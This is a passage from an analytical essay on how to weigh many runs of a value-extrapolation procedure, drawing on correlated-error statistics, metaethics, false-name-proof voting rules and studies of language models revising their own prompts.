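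The last method counts the people whose values the runs extrapolate. If one person's eighty runs all stop at K, and two other people have ten runs each that all stop at U, K leads 80 to 20 in runs but loses two to one in people. This fits coherent extrapolated volition, since using more computing time on someone's reflection doesn't entitle that person to a larger say. The method can't decide the original example, where all hundred runs concern one person. Its defenders can answer that it was meant to be combined with another method. Each person could have one vote, divided among that person's endpoints by fixed weights or by a random sample.

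### Runs as evidence

An endpoint can be evidence about what someone would value, but many runs of one procedure reaching the same endpoint may add little to that evidence, because the runs may share faults. Similarly, sixty thermometers from one faulty batch give little more evidence about the temperature than one of them does.

A standard formula from statistics measures the loss. Let each of n runs estimate the same number, such as how highly the person would rate plan u after reflection. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has a variance made up of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

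σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent runs would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of runs:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Sixty runs count as | Forty runs count as | U's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 37.7 | 28.8 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 8.70 | 8.16 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.95 | 50.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The effective number of runs never exceeds 1/ρ, however many runs there are. At a correlation of 0.5, sixty more K runs raise K's effective number only from 1.95 to 1.98. Replaying old runs with the same starting points and random seeds adds nothing, since ρ is then 1. On the evidence reading, new K runs should therefore mostly split K's existing weight, and should add to it only to the extent that they could have gone wrong independently.

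The formula assumes that all runs are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It applies to the average of numerical estimates, but an endpoint is a whole value system. Applying it to each family separately also assumes that the errors at U are unrelated to the errors at K. If one fault can affect both, all hundred runs together count as 1.98, so adding 1.97 to 1.95 would be a mistake. No one knows ρ either, or can infer it from agreement among the runs.

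An effective number also isn't a credence. Suppose exactly one of U and K is right, the two are initially equally likely, and each independent run finds the right one 60% of the time. Each run that reaches U then multiplies the odds for U by 1.5, and each run that reaches K divides them by 1.5. If 100 runs split 60 to 40, the odds are 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to 1 for U, so giving U 60% of the seats would badly understate the evidence. If the runs are highly correlated, the same split might leave the odds close to even, and a 60% share would overstate the evidence.

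### Endpoints as parties with claims

Two sisters who grew up in the same house and read the same books may have highly correlated opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula would count them as 1.33 people. That discount is sensible if they are guessing the weight of a cow, but not if they are voting on a law, because each of them has to live under it and has her own claim to a say, even if they share the same values.

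For a hundred runs on one person, the evidence reading seems better. The person has a single claim, and the runs are attempts to find out what the person would want done with it. This is less clear if a run simulates the person in enough detail to be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that running the same program twice produces "twice as much" conscious experience, other things being equal. Each run might then have a claim to decent treatment, but it wouldn't follow that each has a vote on what the original person values.

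*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a case where the two readings differ as much as they can. A hundred copies of a simulated world run in different places without influencing one another, and they stay identical because they are deterministic and have the same inputs. The last ninety-nine provide no further evidence about how that world develops, but they may matter as much as the first because people with interests live in them.

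### Whether there is anything to converge on

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. For a realist, at most one of two conflicting endpoints can be fully right, so if runs reach conflicting endpoints, some of them have gone wrong. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) recasts this dispute as a spectrum of predictions about what happens when people restate their values in a new picture of the world. At the realist end, values that started far apart become very similar because they turn out to refer to aspects of one underlying phenomenon. At the anti-realist end, values that started close together end far apart, depending on the details of the restatement.

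A realist therefore has reason to care how many runs reach the same endpoint, but mainly how varied those runs are. Ten runs that reach U from opposed starting points are better evidence than sixty that began nearly in agreement. Even then, convergence wouldn't prove realism, since shared biology or culture could also produce it. And since a majority can be wrong, a realist can side with the forty K runs against the sixty if the K runs have better arguments.

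For an anti-realist, there may be no right answer beyond the split itself. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* argues that if someone would confidently adopt very different values in different runs of their moral reflection, their idealized values are under-defined. There is then no uniquely correct account of what they value, though under-definedness comes in degrees. More runs would measure the 60 to 40 split more precisely but would not resolve it.

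Faced with such a split, an anti-realist could say that U is 60% the person's own value system and K is 40%, and divide the votes accordingly. Another could say that both are acceptable and that the proportions don't matter. Anyone who takes the first view has to explain why these starting points, in these proportions, define the person. The most natural explanation is that the person now endorses them as a fair way to reflect, which again means fixing the weights in advance. So an anti-realist has more reason than a realist to insist on fixed weights, because for a realist the starting points are only instruments, and the best selection is whichever exposes the most errors.

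Correlation between runs still matters under anti-realism. Even if there are no moral facts, there can be a psychological fact about what a person would value after reflection, and a simulation can get it wrong. For example, a bug could send every run to U.

### Votes that anyone can duplicate

Organizers of anonymous online votes face a similar problem, because one person can open several accounts. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified all the rules that treat every option alike and under which no voter ever gains by casting additional votes or by staying away. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that all voters prefer, or tosses a coin if they disagree.

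Under any such rule, u and k each have a 50% chance unless the vote is unanimous, so votes of 60 to 40, 100 to 60 and 99 to 1 all give the same odds. These rules also reward duplicated options. If u appears as u1 and u2, a random pick among the three options gives U's side a two-thirds chance. Drawing a pair gives the same chance, because one of the three possible pairs consists of the two variants and a coin flip decides the other two, for a total of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

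Voting rules can do better if additional votes cost something. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) presents a rule for two options that selects the majority's choice with a probability approaching 100% as the number of voters grows. But if voters can form groups and share the cost of extra votes, the best rule has a relatively low chance of selecting the majority's choice, even in large electorates. Cost would also be a weak deterrent in an extrapolation, because one more run might take some computing time but could help someone gain control over what a very powerful AI system does.

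A better solution is to drop anonymity. Conitzer's theorem covers rules that can use only the ballots, but the operator of an extrapolation can also log the starting point and random seed behind every endpoint. Fixed weights rely on this log, which lets the operator identify a repeated vote and make it share the earlier vote's weight. The operator then doesn't need a rule under which votes hardly matter.

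If the log is missing or untrustworthy, a statistical check may still help. Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012), in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, treat each voter as having a random number of identities and propose a test of the result in two-option elections. A clear lead may not be enough, because if each voter could have cast up to two votes, the sixty votes for u might come from thirty voters and the forty for k from forty.

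People may also become copyable. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds that can reproduce as quickly as software. Under ordinary democratic principles, such minds could soon form a huge majority and control taxation and property law. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves exactly, constitutions would change to stop people from winning elections by buying the most "voting-clones". One possible change would require people to share their voting power with their copies, so someone who made 99 copies would have a hundredth of a vote, as would each copy.

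This applies split invariance to citizens. It works well when the copies are first made, but looks worse forty years later, when they have families and different jobs and opinions but still only a hundredth of a vote each. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a principle under which two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. This seems to favour a full vote for every copy.

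In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal moral status doesn't require equal treatment in every respect, and that there could be overriding practical reasons to limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication. Such limits would weaken the incentive to make them. They conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the production. Regulation has an advantage over fractional votes because it lets every mind that is created vote as an equal.

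Runs of an extrapolation don't raise this difficulty in the same form. If a run is only a calculation about someone else, it loses nothing by sharing weight with other runs. The operator can also cap the number of runs in advance without restricting anyone's freedom to reproduce.

### Experiments with language models

No one has yet completed a full extrapolation, so there are no repeated runs to compare. In the closest experiments, language models revise their own instructions or discuss values repeatedly. The endpoints agree moderately, and shared training could explain most of the agreement.

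Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro. Each began with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It could write a new prompt, test it in conversations, adopt it and start again, until it declared that no further change would help or reached a limit, usually twenty versions. Each model had nine runs: three with no assigned goal, three with the goal of making itself happier, and three with the goal of making itself better.

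Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model. Stroganov compared final prompts by dividing the number of value terms two prompts shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.59 for two runs of the same model and only somewhat lower, 0.48, for runs of models from rival companies.

Reflection doesn't seem to have produced the shared values, because they were already present in the first prompt each model wrote. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any revision, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own direct answers than to any other model's. Nine runs of one model therefore seem more like repeated readings from one instrument than independent inquiries. Agreement between different companies' models is only slightly better evidence, since the models learn from overlapping texts and are all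 trained as helpful assistants.

It can also be hard to say where a run ends. In 23 of the study's 54 runs, the model never declared itself finished. One Gemini run kept returning to personas it had already used. It was "the Weaver" in version 19 and "the Gardener" in version 20, so a limit one step lower would have recorded a different endpoint. GPT-4o went through 101 versions in one run without stopping. Stroganov compared answers given before and after twenty of its revisions, and a blind judge had no reliable preference in any of the twenty cases. The wording had changed a great deal, but the test detected no change in behaviour. The overlap figures should be read cautiously too, because they measure what the prompts state rather than what the models do.

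In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style. Debates by different models started close together and drifted into different regions. When selected debates were repeated with new random seeds, they returned to similar regions. The same thing happened when the copies had no opposing sides to defend.

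Their numerical measure of separation is less convincing than the repeated debates as evidence that a model's endpoint depends on the model. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies. All eight models scored above one, which Ko and Geiping treat as a sign of separation. But two models with identical sets of replies would score two, because the distance between their replies includes the spread of both sets. Four of the eight models scored below two.

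Other studies suggest how a procedure can push all its runs the same way. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that asking models to reason step by step systematically shifts their values, strengthening self-enhancement and conservation, two broad groups psychologists use to classify human values. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Mao and colleagues asked models to correct their own answers over several rounds. The answers stabilized, which Liu, Mao and colleagues attribute to the repeated instruction activating the same moral concepts each time. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) found that models evaluating their own reasoning without outside input mostly rephrased earlier conclusions. A single check against something external temporarily restored progress, so runs can stop because they lack new input.

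An endpoint may also be stable because of where the run began. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* describes models that were given self-contradictory identities in their system prompts and kept preferring them when offered coherent ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed weaker versions of this pattern.

Two informal experiments reach opposite conclusions about convergence. In *Preliminary Evidence for Value Convergence in AI Models*, the models tested mostly endorsed a particular proposal, from 50% of trials for a small Llama model to 70% for a newer one, though the paper acknowledges that training on human feedback may have influenced this. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* asked 22 models from five companies which changes to themselves they would prefer. All rejected plainly harmful changes. Anthropic's models also strongly preferred changes that would make them more aligned (correlations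 of 0.62 to 0.72), while Grok 4.1 showed almost no such preference (0.037). The paper concludes that alignment results from developers training for it, and that models would not reach it by themselves.

The second conclusion fits Stroganov's results better, but neither experiment separates the effects of training from those of reflection. A test that separated them would need models trained on different texts by different methods. The models would have to start from opposed values and be given the same arguments in different orders, and the test would have to compare the endpoints' recommendations as well as their self-descriptions.
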